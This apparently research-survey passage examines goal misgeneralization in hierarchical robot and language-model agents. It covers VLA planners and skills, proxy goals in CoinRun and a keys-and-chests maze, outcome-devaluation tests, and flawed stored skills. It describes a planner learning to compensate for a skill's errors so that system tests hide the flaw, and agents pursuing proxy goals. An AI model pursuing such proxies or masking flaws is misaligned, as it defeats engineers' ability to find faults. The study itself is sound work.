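This experiment concerns a faulty check rather than a faulty skill, and it made each error independent of the last. Hu and colleagues warn that a real detector may miss the same success many times in a row. False successes could also persist, since a detector that can't tell the red cup from the blue one would accept the blue cup at every check.

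In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation*, Schakkal, Zandonati and colleagues (2025) report failures in both the robot's skills and the checks on whether each skill was complete. Their humanoid robot had to pick up a bag and place it on another table. GPT-4o planned the sequence of skills, and a smaller vision-language model watched short video clips and judged about once a second whether the current skill was complete.

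The picking skill succeeded in 27 of 30 separate trials and the placing skill in 25 of 30, which would predict success in 75% of full runs. The complete system succeeded in 29 of 40, or 73%. The most common failure was ordinary clumsiness, in which a skill stalled, usually while grasping, because the object was in an unfamiliar position. The next most common was a monitor reporting success too early, for example when the bag was resting on the edge of the table. The least common was the planner choosing the wrong steps.

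Schakkal and colleagues report this order but give no counts. Their monitor could output only "completed" or "in progress", so it could not report that a skill had finished with the wrong result. If the robot had picked up the wrong bag, either output would have been misleading.

### What the planner remembers

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, memory of the current attempt made little difference to success on long tasks, even though a planner could use it to avoid repeating commands that had failed. The success rate stayed between 57.8% and 59.9% whether the planner could see one past step, three, five or all of them. A summary of the current attempt didn't help either.

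Lessons from earlier attempts were more useful. Hu and colleagues ran the system ten times on the same task, then had a vision-language model summarise what the VLA could and couldn't do. With this summary, success on reasoning tasks rose from 72.6% to 80.3%. The summary gives the planner a rough model of the skills, learned from experience, so it no longer has to rely only on what each command is supposed to do.

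The benefit for long tasks is less certain. Success rose from 52.4% to 60.0% with the summary, but another table in the study gives 58.2% for what should be the same system without it, which would reduce the gain to 1.8 percentage points.

### The screw and the hammer

Remembering a failure helps a planner little if it has no other command to try. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a real robot arm. The planner, Gemini 3.0, received the earlier images and commands and issued a new command every 20 steps. In one version of the system, the planner could name only subtasks, such as "grasp the screw".

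In one recorded run, a screw, a corn cob, a mushroom and a plate were on the table. The planner commanded the arm to grasp the screw, but the arm picked up the corn. The planner detected the mistake, had the arm release the corn and repeated the command to grasp the screw. The arm picked up the corn again, then picked up the mushroom on the next two attempts. The planner described every error correctly but could only repeat the command.

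The arm grasped something each time, but the command didn't determine which object it picked up, so this is clearly a failure of steerability rather than ordinary clumsiness. The word "screw" did not appear in the skill's training data, so the skill may have defaulted to familiar objects nearby. That would resemble a proxy goal, and this case is the closest these complete systems come to showing one. But the arm chose two different objects in four attempts, and the experimenters didn't move the objects to find out what determined its choice.

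In the full version, the planner could also command motions, such as "move left", or point to a position in the image, as in "pick up the object at [x, y]". When the arm confused a hammer with a vegetable, the planner inferred that the hammer was further to the right and the gripper was too low, then commanded "move right and up to the hammer handle".

Chen and colleagues scored task progress, the average share of a task's steps that the robot completed.

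| Task | Planner limited to subtasks | Planner free to choose the kind of command |
|---|---|---|
| Put the screw on the plate | 30% | 80% |
| Put the hammer on the towel | 60% | 80% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 64% | 84% |

The less restricted planner did better than the limited one on all ten tasks. A version that could use the other kinds of command but didn't reason before answering averaged 78%, still well above the limited planner, which did reason. In these trials, having more ways to command the skill mattered more than reasoning about which subtask to request.

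The two versions differed only in which commands the planner could use, so the skill could often reach the right object when the command was worded differently. This meets the capability condition of Shah and colleagues, who count rewording a prompt as a light adjustment. The failures with the screw and hammer are therefore better described as misdirection than as an inability to handle the objects.

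### A human in the planner's place

Chen and colleagues also put a person in the planner's role. The person had to wait at least two seconds before changing a command, which prevented them from steering the arm by hand. With every kind of command available, the person succeeded nearly 100% of the time on a separate set of tasks. Evidently the skill could make the necessary movements, and the difficulty was in finding commands that produced them.

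The person then repeated the tasks with one kind of command at a time. Each kind worked better than giving the VLA the ordinary task instruction. Pointing to a position or tracing a path for the gripper worked best for objects with unfamiliar names. Motion commands worked best for tasks about left and right, and were the best kind overall. Naming a subtask was not the best choice for any group of tasks, but it was reliable for familiar objects.

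Even a simple motion command triggers learned habits. "Move left" typically sent an empty gripper left and down towards an object, but could send it towards a container if it was holding something. This often helped, but with two objects on the same side, the arm could reach for the wrong one. Pointing commands could also fail, as in one run with Gemini as the planner, when the arm reached for the wrong banana and the planner switched to motion commands.

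Some failures remained even with all these options. After placing an object correctly, the arm sometimes ignored the next command and picked the same object up again. Chen and colleagues suspect that a bias in the training data caused this. A command to move away without grasping could prevent the second pickup, but the planner had trouble finding it.

AI models produced the wider range of commands by relabelling existing demonstrations, turning about 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands without any new robot movements. The method therefore depends on varied demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues say it can't easily be applied to LIBERO, where the demonstrations for each task are too alike. If every demonstration of fetching a cup goes to the same shelf, new labels can describe that movement in more ways but won't teach the skill to go anywhere else.

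### Executors that ignore the plan

A planner may be able to give precise commands and still have no influence. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adapting π0.5 into a two-level system. The planner produces *waypoints*, each specifying a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration. A separate network, the executor, turns each waypoint into movement, but it also receives the camera images and the user's instruction.

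One test of whether the executor used the waypoints replaced every target position with the arm's current position, so the plan told the arm to stay where it was. Success on LIBERO's long tasks remained at 91.0% over 500 starting states. Erasing the target changed the movement by only 0.6% as much as the executor's own random variation did. Swapping the main camera image had 2.8 times the effect of that variation, and swapping the instruction had 1.6 times.

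The planner could therefore no longer steer the executor with target positions. The executor usually did the right task by relying on the images and the instruction, so it had no evident proxy goal, and a normal success rate couldn't reveal the problem. The problem would matter if the planner tried to correct a mistake by sending the arm somewhere else, because the new target would have almost no effect.

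Xie and colleagues then tried to make the executor use the target. They first fed the target directly into every layer of the network. But in training, the distance to the target is almost exactly the sum of the movements that the executor is learning to produce, so the executor could copy the answer from the plan and largely stop using the images. In their second attempt, they added noise to the target during training, sometimes hid it, and fed it directly into the network only in the early stages of generating a movement.

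| Executor | Success with the full plan | Success lost when targets are erased | Response to a changed image, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0% | 0 points | 100% |
| Target fed in directly | 15% | 14 points | 27% |
| Target fed in with limits | 96.2% | 7.4 points | 82% |

The middle version responded strongly to its commands but was nearly useless, because it no longer used the images to correct its course. A skill has to respond to both the plan and the scene, so testing only steerability could favour the wrong executor. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, and the middle one used a different method of generating plans, so small differences between the rows may not be meaningful.

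### Planners and skills that adapt to each other

A planner and a controller can each work reasonably well and still be a poor match. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026), the planner generates pictures of how the scene should look at eight later moments, and the controller moves the robot to match each picture. Both first learned separately from the same human demonstrations. The researchers then ran the system in simulation and retrained each level on the successful runs, keeping the amount of data the same.

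The test was to complete up to five tasks in a row. Grislain and colleagues combined old and new versions of the levels to measure what each level had contributed.

| Planner | Controller | Average tasks completed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.69 |
| Retrained | Original | 2.45 |
| Original | Retrained | 2.86 |
| Retrained | Retrained | 2.89 |

The retrained planner produced pictures that the original controller could match more closely, yet the robot completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues point out that a picture leaves out part of the state, so the arm can match it after approaching or grasping the object in a way that makes the task fail. These results show a mismatch between the planner and the controller, but they don't indicate that the controller had a proxy goal.

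The retrained controller had also become more specialised to the planner's pictures. When it received pictures from human demonstrations instead, it succeeded in 87.6% of single tasks, compared with 90.0% for the original. Three rounds of training with a growing dataset still raised the average number of tasks completed in a row from 2.69 to 4.28.

Adaptation between levels could, however, hide a bad skill. If the planner swaps two command words and the VLA swaps their meanings, their combined behavior stays the same. Training that rewards only the final result therefore does not favor keeping the words' ordinary meanings. If the skill is frozen and already misinterprets its commands, the planner can learn to give the wrong command to compensate.

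Suppose that vials A and B have been swapped in 80% of a laboratory's scenes, and that the fetching skill always goes to the named vial's old slot. A planner that always names the vial the task requires gets the right one in only 20% of scenes. A planner that observes the rack and is rewarded for the right final result can learn to name the other vial whenever the two have been swapped. It then gets the right vial every time, so a test of the whole system doesn't reveal the skill's flaw.

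The flaw reappears when someone changes either the skill or the planner. If an engineer repairs the skill so that it fetches whatever vial the planner names, the planner will still name the wrong one in 80% of scenes, and success will fall to 20%. The same happens if a new planner uses the old skill as its name describes. Anyone reading the commands could also mistake which vial the robot was using.

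This example is an inference from how joint training works. Grislain and colleagues don't report any such commands, and their method may even discourage them, because the retrained planner learns from pictures of scenes the controller actually reached. Its commands should therefore match their effects more closely. A planner that learns from reward alone isn't constrained in this way.

A planner can work around a flawed skill openly. Gemini did this when it stopped naming the hammer and told the arm which way to move. Its commands still described what the arm was meant to do, so an engineer could read them and find out what the skill had got wrong.

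### When seeing the result rescues the plan

Seeing the result, like retrying, helps most when the skill is clumsy rather than misdirected. With a misdirected skill, the planner also needs a command that will have a different effect in the same scene. The planner that requested the screw had no such command until it could use motions and positions. Even a perfect diagnosis won't help if the skill ignores its commands altogether, as the executor ignored its target positions.

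The error also has to be visible while the robot can still undo it. If the arm picks up a corn cob instead of a screw, the mistake is easy to see and the arm can put the cob down. Picking up the wrong vial may be harder to notice, because two vials may differ only in their labels.

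## When the planner itself has the wrong goal

A robot that could read every label would still pour the wrong vial if its planner had learned the wrong goal. Suppose the requested vial always had a blue cap in the planner's training, and the planner learned to choose blue caps. When someone requests a vial with a red cap, the planner commands the arm to fetch the blue one. The arm fetches it, and the robot carries it to the beaker and pours. Every skill has had its nominal effect, so a check that compares each result with its command would not detect the error.

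### Where a planner's proxy can be

The wrong goal may lie in a learned reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with an agent called PlaNet. PlaNet learns a model that estimates the current state, a *transition model* that predicts how actions change the state, and a *reward model* that predicts the reward in each state. Before acting, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and adds up the predicted rewards. A planner that chooses among skills can work the same way, with skill models in place of the transition model. If every rewarded pour in training came from a blue-capped vial, the reward model may give a high score to any pour from a blue-capped vial. In the formula for the gap between predicted and actual value, this error appears in the reward term, even if the planner predicts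 perfectly where every skill ends.

The planner's estimate of long-term value can also be wrong even when the reward is right. A planner that searches only two or three skills ahead needs this estimate to evaluate the states where its search stops, and training may have made the estimate too high for states with a blue cap in the gripper. Other planners replace search with a trained policy that maps each situation directly to the next subgoal, and that policy can learn a proxy just as a skill can. The robot that served whoever sat at the head of the table could have had a planner of this kind.

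Bad subgoals don't always come from a proxy. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) describes a common training method that relabels states the agent passed through as its subgoals. This helps the lower level but leads the higher level to repeatedly waste decisions on ineffective subgoals. Nothing suggests that such a planner is competently pursuing some other outcome, so this looks more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralization.

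*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates the two kinds of failure to the two levels of an agent. It interprets goal misgeneralization as being about whether the agent's targets are valid, and capability failure as being about how competently the agent reaches them. This describes a faulty planner well, but it doesn't cover the skill that fetched the blue cup, which was competent and had a valid target from its planner. The paper also uses an estimator that can reject bad targets, but rejecting infeasible ones wouldn't help with the vials, because the blue-capped vial is easy to reach.

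### Collecting keys instead of opening chests

A planner can also go wrong by treating a useful step as the goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in a flat agent, using a maze that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up keys by touching them, used up one key for each chest it opened, and earned a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys had no use.

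In the test, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this goal was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

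The proxy was imperfect even in training, since an agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing. The damage was also fairly mild. Collecting a spare key delays the next chest, which lowers the discounted return, but the agent opens fewer chests only if it never gets to them. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low reward in the new situation, so the episodes that the agent spent trying to collect keys already in its inventory fit it best.

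A planner might have two skills, "fetch a key" and "open a chest". If the planner had learned to pursue keys as a proxy for opening chests, both skills would work perfectly, but it would call "fetch a key" too often. Retraining the skills would not help, because the error is in the planner's goal.

### Two proxies in one agent

An agent's value estimate and its behaviour can point to different goals, so a planner's value estimate may not reveal its goal. Langosco and colleagues found this mismatch in the CoinRun agent, which they had trained with an *actor-critic* method. In this method, the actor chooses the movements and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training.

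To find out what raised the critic's value estimates, they compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An analysis of which parts of the image influenced the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

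Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor that pursued the states its critic valued most should therefore have stopped at the wall, or come back after going through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The reward had been for the coin, but the actor's proxy was moving right and the critic's was being next to the wall.

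If a planner had used this critic to compare possible end states, it would probably have stopped at the wall. The agent's behaviour depended on which part was in control. Langosco and colleagues add that a mismatch like this could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values. The actor and critic are only an analogy for a skill and a planner, since the critic gives no commands during an episode. Still, the mismatch arose even though both learned from the same levels and rewards, so training a planner and its skills on the same data doesn't guarantee that they will learn the same goal.

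### When a better world model makes the result worse

Ngo and colleagues argue that improving the predictions of a robot that keeps reaching the wrong result could increase goal misgeneralization. In an agent like PlaNet, a better transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent would also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

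The vial robot can put numbers on this. As before, pouring the right vial is worth 1, pouring the wrong one is worth −1 and halting is worth 0. Let $c$ be the chance that the robot completes its plan, and $p$ the share of scenes in which the requested vial has the blue cap. The average value is

$$c\,[p - (1-p)] = c\,(2p - 1).$$

If the requested vial has the blue cap in only 20% of scenes, the average is $-0.6c$, where $c$ is the fraction of plans completed. With a poor model of the laboratory, the planner might choose awkward routes and half its plans might halt, giving an average of −0.30. With a better model, it might complete 85.7% of its plans, lowering the average to −0.51.

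The formula also shows the limits of the argument. If the requested vial had the blue cap in 80% of scenes, the same improvement would raise the average from 0.30 to 0.51. With these values, a better world model makes things worse only if the proxy leads to the wrong vial more than half the time. That threshold falls if mistakes are more harmful. If pouring the wrong vial were worth −10, better predictions would lower the average even if the proxy were right in 90% of scenes, because $0.9 - 0.1 \times 10$ is negative. Ngo and colleagues' thought experiment describes an outcome that could happen, depending on how often the proxy fails and how much harm each failure does.

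Better predictions help when the proxy is in a skill and the planner's goal is right. The fetching skill that always went to the same slot also gave an average of −0.51. With an accurate model of that skill and a way to detect moved vials, the planner can use the robot in the 20% of scenes where the skill works and ask a technician, an option worth 0.5, in the rest. This would raise the average to $0.2 \times 0.857 + 0.8 \times 0.5$, or about 0.57. The planner with the blue-cap proxy has no reason to avoid a skill that brings it blue-capped vials, and if it called the technician, it would ask for a blue-capped vial too.

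| | Proxy in a skill | Proxy in the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Plans affected | Plans that call the skill in a distinguishing situation | Plans for which the proxy favours the wrong outcome, whichever skills they use |
| Response to feedback | A well-aimed planner can change course if it detects the wrong result and has another option | The result matches the command, so the planner carries on unless the feedback corrects its goal |
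| Effect of more planning | None if the skill model is wrong; if it is accurate, the planner can avoid the skill | The planner finds more reliable ways to reach the wrong result |
| Effect of new skills | They may offer a way around the flawed one | They give the planner more ways to reach the wrong result |
| Repair | Retrain the skill or correct its model | Retrain the reward model, value estimate or choice of subgoals |

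Retraining a skill or a planner requires situations where the intended goal and the learned one lead to different actions, but the skill and the planner need different situations. Moving vials around the rack, like moving the coin in CoinRun, could help a skill that relies on a slot. It would not help a planner that relies on blue caps, which needs requests for vials with other caps.

### Whether a planner's error is worse

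The table seems to show that a proxy in the planner is the more serious problem. This fits a general argument by Langosco and colleagues that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. A planner's abilities include every skill in its library. If engineers add a skill for unlocking cabinets, the planner with the blue-cap proxy can also take blue-capped vials from the cabinets.

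But the key-collecting agent mostly wasted time. A planner's proxy can be narrow, and a skill's proxy can affect many planners if they share a library. The skill can also do more damage within a single laboratory. Suppose a laboratory handles 100 requests a day, 60 of them use the slot-bound fetching skill, and the vial has moved in 80% of those. The skill then spoils 48 requests. If only ten requests a day are for vials without blue caps, the planner's proxy spoils at most ten.

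Errors in a skill can also be harder to stop. A skill that tips its vial over whichever container is on the left may ruin a sample before the planner regains control. If a planner gives its commands in ordinary language, they leave a record, and an engineer who sees "fetch the blue vial" next to a request for the red one can find the fault without watching the arm. Planners may also be easier to replace. Chen and colleagues put a person in the planner's role without changing the robot's skill.

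The worst case seems worse for planners than for skills, because a planner with the wrong goal can use every skill that anyone adds later. But a typical error in a planner isn't necessarily more harmful than a typical error in a skill. The harm depends on how many plans the proxy affects, how bad the wrong result is and how soon someone notices.

### Why one scene can't locate the error

Before repairing a robot, an engineer has to know whether the planner or the skill is at fault, and may not be able to tell from one failure. For example, a rack might hold a blue-capped vial and a red-capped vial. The fetching skill learned from commands for both colours, but the blue vial was always on the left and the red one on the right, so a flawed version of the skill goes to the side where the named vial used to be. The planner learned only from requests for the blue vial, so a flawed version always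 commands "fetch blue".

Someone now asks for the red vial after the two vials have swapped places. If the planner is sound and the skill is flawed, the planner sends "fetch red" and the skill moves the arm to the right, where it picks up the blue vial. A flawed planner with a sound skill produces the same movement and result, because the planner sends "fetch blue" and the skill finds the blue vial on the right.

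The same problem arises in studies of people. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that one action can come from pursuing a goal, from habit or from both, so the behaviour alone doesn't reveal its source.

Reading the planner's command would show whether the planner or the skill is at fault here. But some planners send their skills a list of numbers instead of words, and a planner and skill that trained together may use words in unusual ways. The engineer can also put the vials back on their usual sides and request the red one again. The sound planner with the flawed skill will then bring the red vial, while the flawed planner with the sound skill will still bring the blue one.

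### Swapping planners and skills

An engineer who has a trusted planner and a trusted skill can also swap in either or both. The next table gives the result of each of the four combinations in all four scenes.

| Request and scene | Both sound | Sound planner, flawed skill | Flawed planner, sound skill | Both flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, usual sides | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Blue, sides swapped | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
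| Red, usual sides | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Red, sides swapped | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Correct scenes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The total number of scenes a robot gets right is little help in finding which part is flawed. A robot with both flaws gets two scenes right, and it still gets two right if the engineer replaces only the planner or only the skill. Someone comparing these totals might conclude that neither part was at fault, but replacing both brings the total to four. The individual scenes are more informative, because a flawed skill fails when the vials change sides and a flawed planner fails when the request changes.

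In the last scene the two errors cancel. The planner wrongly commands "fetch blue", the skill goes to the blue vial's old place on the left, and the red vial happens to be there. If that scene made up 70% of the robot's work and the other three made up 10% each, the robot would succeed 80% of the time with both flaws. Repairing only the planner or only the skill would cut its success to 20%.

Here the errors cancel by luck, but a planner can also learn to compensate for a skill's errors. This is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring how well the skills work on their own before blaming the planner.

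*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a swap test on HIQL, an existing two-level method that did badly on long tasks. The experimenters kept its low-level policy and replaced the high-level one with an *oracle*, which always supplied the best subgoal within a short distance. The system then did well, so most of the fault lay in the high level. The same procedure for deriving a policy from value estimates had worked at the low level, so the paper suggests that the high level's estimates were the problem. This doesn't show that the high level had learned a proxy goal, because inaccurate estimates may just be noisy. The oracle also gave the low-level policy only easy subgoals, so the test could have missed a skill that goes wrong on harder ones.

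Replacing a part can also create a mismatch between the levels, like the one Grislain and colleagues found. A poor result after a swap may therefore come from how the parts work together, so the replacement needs to have worked with similar commands before.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists can change how much a rat values an outcome, though they can't give it a new planner. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual *outcome-devaluation* test. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then let it eat that food until it is full, or make the food nauseating, and return it to the lever. The lever now delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn from the results of pressing it. If the rat presses less, it must know what the lever used to produce and be taking the new value into account.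 If it keeps pressing, researchers usually call the behaviour a habit.

*Predictive representations* (2024) describes an influential account that links goal-directed behaviour to planning and habits to caching. Rats' behaviour tended to look goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training.

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, propose that the two systems form a hierarchy. With practice, an animal joins several actions into a *chunk*, which it chooses and carries out as a single unit. When choosing, the animal evaluates the chunk by its final outcome and doesn't consider the outcomes of the actions inside it, much as a planner with a skill model doesn't examine the skill's individual movements.

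Part of their evidence comes from an earlier experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions for different outcomes. When the experimenters devalued one outcome or weakened its link to the actions, the rats performed the sequence that led to it less often, but the individual actions didn't respond. The individual actions looked habitual, even though the rats were choosing the sequences for their outcomes. A planner with stored skills would produce a similar pattern if it stopped calling a skill whose outcome had lost its value, while the movements inside the skill stayed the same.

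Balleine and Dezfouli found signs of chunks in people too. In their task, people made a first choice that led to one of two slot machines, then chose an arm on that machine. Each first choice usually led to the same machine but sometimes to the other. After a reward, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even when a different machine had come up. They responded in under 379 milliseconds when they completed such a sequence, compared with more than 437 when they didn't.

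Balleine and Dezfouli also discuss a theory by Cushman and Morris that is closer to the case of a planner with the wrong goal. In that theory, habit selects the goal and the animal then plans flexibly to reach it. Balleine and Dezfouli object that this stretches the usual meaning of habit, and would treat goal selection as part of the goal-directed system. Under either description, flexible planning doesn't guarantee that a robot's goal is well chosen.

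### Using devaluation on a machine

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version for AI agents. Experimenters would first train an agent through the consequences of its actions. They would then either set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The first method can affect only a planner that is still learning. The paper also warns that an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour reveals little unless the experimenters also intervene on the agent.

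An engineer could tell the vial robot's planner that the requested sample is contaminated and that nobody should pour it. A planner that aims for useful samples should stop. If it still commands the pour, it may be pursuing blue caps, acting from habit, or failing to use the message. To find out whether the cap matters, the engineer would then have to change the cap but keep the same sample. If the planner stops but the arm finishes a fetch it had already started, this shows only that the skill doesn't respond partway through to the change in the sample's value, not that the skill has a proxy goal.

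Animals also respond to feedback differently from frozen skills. Balleine and Dezfouli note that even extensively trained rats quickly stop pressing the lever when it delivers the devalued food. Their habits persist in the test because the lever delivers nothing. A frozen skill would continue in both cases, so the planner has to make the correction.

### Problems with the test

If an animal keeps acting for an outcome after it has been devalued, that is weak evidence of a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that the animal may be confused or forgetful, or may fail to connect what it knows about the outcome with what it now wants. Its behaviour would then look habitual even though a faulty goal-directed system was producing it. Researchers also infer a habit from the absence of an effect, after finding no difference between responses for devalued and valued outcomes.

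Animals may still take the outcome into account partway through a chunk, contrary to what the theory implies. Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, trained rats to press a left lever and then a right one, for either 20 or 60 days. After eating their fill of the food they had been working for, both groups performed the sequence less often, which fits the idea that animals choose a sequence for its outcome. But the theory also predicts that rats will hesitate before starting a devalued sequence and then finish it at full speed. The rats trained for 60 days instead started about as quickly as usual and slowed down between the two presses.

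*Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* describes another experiment, in which whole sequences came under habitual control when the task encouraged automatic behaviour. We therefore can't safely assume that the choice of a sequence always responds to its outcome while the steps inside it never do.

The results from people are harder still to interpret. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through extra training and failed each time. Later studies found that many participants kept responding for a devalued food even after little training, and the researchers concluded that habits had formed quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of these people still wanted the food. They replaced the food with money and told participants that one of the two rewards would now reduce their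 earnings. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the other 36 changed theirs to some extent. Those 36 also rated the devalued reward higher than the other 71 did.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed two of the earlier datasets and again found that people adjusted less when the devaluation had been less effective. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32 across the three datasets, so weak devaluation probably explains only part of the habit-like behaviour. The same problem applies to machines, so before concluding that a planner's choices do not depend on an outcome's value, an experimenter has to confirm that the planner's estimate of that value has changed.

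### Agents without a clear boundary

All these tests assume that an agent's planner is separate from its skills. Ngo and colleagues argue that a single network could also plan, if it learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and internal activity. They say it is an open question how far existing networks do this. Such a network may have no separate planner or skill to replace, and the same connections may help both to choose a goal and to pursue it.

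Even then, part of the distinction remains. An engineer can change the request but leave the vials in place, or move the vials but keep the request, and see which change leads to the wrong result. This identifies which information the network uses badly, and therefore which training examples it needs, but it doesn't establish that one part of the network plans and another acts.

Separate components don't guarantee a clear boundary either. In Xie, Ma and colleagues' two-level robot, the executor did the right task even without the planner's target positions, so in practice the executor was choosing the task. Replacing the planner would have revealed little about the robot's goal.

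## Stored skills in language-model agents

Planner and skill are especially hard to separate in a language-model agent, because the same model often chooses a stored skill and then carries it out. These agents write code, fill in spreadsheets and answer customers by calling software tools. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that an agent without stored skills has to work out from scratch how to fix a kind of bug it has already fixed a hundred times. Developers therefore save procedures in files that the agent can load, and some agents write such files themselves.

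### Choosing a skill by its description

A typical skill is a folder built around a text file. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists its usual contents: a name and description, the steps to follow, examples or scripts, and suggested tests. Other skills are mostly code. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, treats its solution to each new task as a candidate for its library of programs. Some agents instead store past cases, with the action they took and the feedback they received.

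Jiang and colleagues map stored skills onto options and add an interface that gives each skill's name, inputs and outputs. A skill's policy can be written instructions, a program, a trained controller or a mixture.

The planner is the language model that picks skills from the library. In *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026), this model receives a task and a list of 196 skills, each with a name and a one-line description. For example, the description for flood detection mentions comparing water levels with thresholds and counting flood days. The model outputs an ordered sequence of skills, and their full instructions are added to the agent's prompt only afterward. The one-line description therefore serves as the nominal effect, the outcome that the plan relies on.

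A planner may choose skills without considering the current situation. One prompt in *Skill-V* (2026) has a model judge whether each skill could help at some point in the task, using only the task's objective and the skill's declared scope. This is a sensible first filter, because earlier steps may create the conditions a skill needs. But it can't exclude a skill that seems relevant but relies on an assumption that is false in the current situation.

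### Where the comparison with a trained policy fails

A written skill has no effect until a model reads it, unlike the robot's fetching skill, which was a network that turned images into movements. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), the model generates each action from the current state and the skill's written procedure, and it also determines whether the written stopping condition holds. *SkillAlign* (2026) calls skills "procedural priors" because they bias the agent towards a way of working without fixing what it does. The model can change a step that doesn't fit, and two models may act differently on the same file.

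Stored code is closer to a cached policy, since a script does the same thing each time it receives the same input. But the agent can usually read the script before running it, and can edit it or write another.

Goal misgeneralization arises through learning, so a skill file that a person writes with an unsuitable default is not an example of it. Skills that an agent writes from its own successful runs are closer, because the agent may record a detail that accompanied success without contributing to it. For example, if the data it needed was always in the same folder, it might include "open the file in that folder" in the procedure.

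Results from SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks with accompanying skills, hint at goal misgeneralization in stored skills. Jiang and colleagues report that curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. They attribute the drop to incorrect or overly specific rules, but the average doesn't show how many of those rules came from a coincidence.

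### Following a relevant skill to the wrong result

Dong and colleagues looked for failures caused by skills. They took 84 tasks from SkillsBench and 490 programming tasks from a second benchmark, and added public skills whose names and descriptions resembled those of the curated skills. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time. They then searched for pairs of runs on the same task, differing only in the skill provided, in which the agent failed with one skill but passed with a different skill or none.

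Removing doubtful and duplicate cases left 125 failures. In 86, the agent got a required part of the task wrong, left it out, or spent so long on the skill's procedure that it didn't finish. In 24, it put its work in the wrong place, often because it followed the code's usual layout instead of using the location the task specified. In 13, the skill led it to use software that didn't work or didn't match what the grader used. Only 2 failures came from misjudging whether the skill applied. The study's design partly explains this low number, since the added skills all resembled suitable ones and the agent could decline to load them.

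In several of the cases they describe, the agent did competent work for a slightly different task:

- One task asked for a program that answers questions from documents, with adjustable settings for searching the documents and for the language model. The skill's example included only the search settings. The agent made those adjustable and left out the model's.
- A spreadsheet task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. The agent divided correctly but didn't multiply by 100, so every value was a hundred times too small.
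- A third task was to add a file to an old copy of a spreadsheet library. The agent found the old copy incompatible, installed a modern one and tested its work against that. The grader used the old copy, which the agent in the passing run had repaired.

The passing runs are relevant to Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system be capable of reaching the intended goal, because the same model completed the same task. But each comparison uses single runs, so chance may explain some of the differences. In 87 of the 125 cases, the passing run had another skill, which may have given the agent help it needed. If so, the first skill was useless rather than harmful. The 38 comparisons in which the passing run had no skill are better evidence of harm.

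The document program's failure is best classified as a case of ill-fitting instructions. The example was adequate for programs that needed only search settings, and the file had not acquired a goal through training. Any proxy goal would be in the model. Dong and colleagues observe that the agent often treats a relevant skill's examples and defaults as requirements of the task. During the model's training, copying a good example may usually have coincided with doing what the user asked. An experimenter could test this by changing the example but not the request and seeing whether the agent's work changes with it. The spreadsheet and library failures could have the same source, but they could also be ordinary mistakes that the skill made more likely.

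### When the agent works around the defect

A flaw in a skill's files often has no effect on the result. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies, such as documentation that requires a chart's data to be sorted when the script never sorts it. About two thirds of the skills had at least one inconsistency.

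They then built 49 tasks, each based on one real inconsistency, and tested three models on them under three conditions: no skill, the flawed skill, and a minimally repaired version of it. The scores below are the average share of automatic checks passed. The last two columns count runs with the flawed skill, out of 147 for each model.

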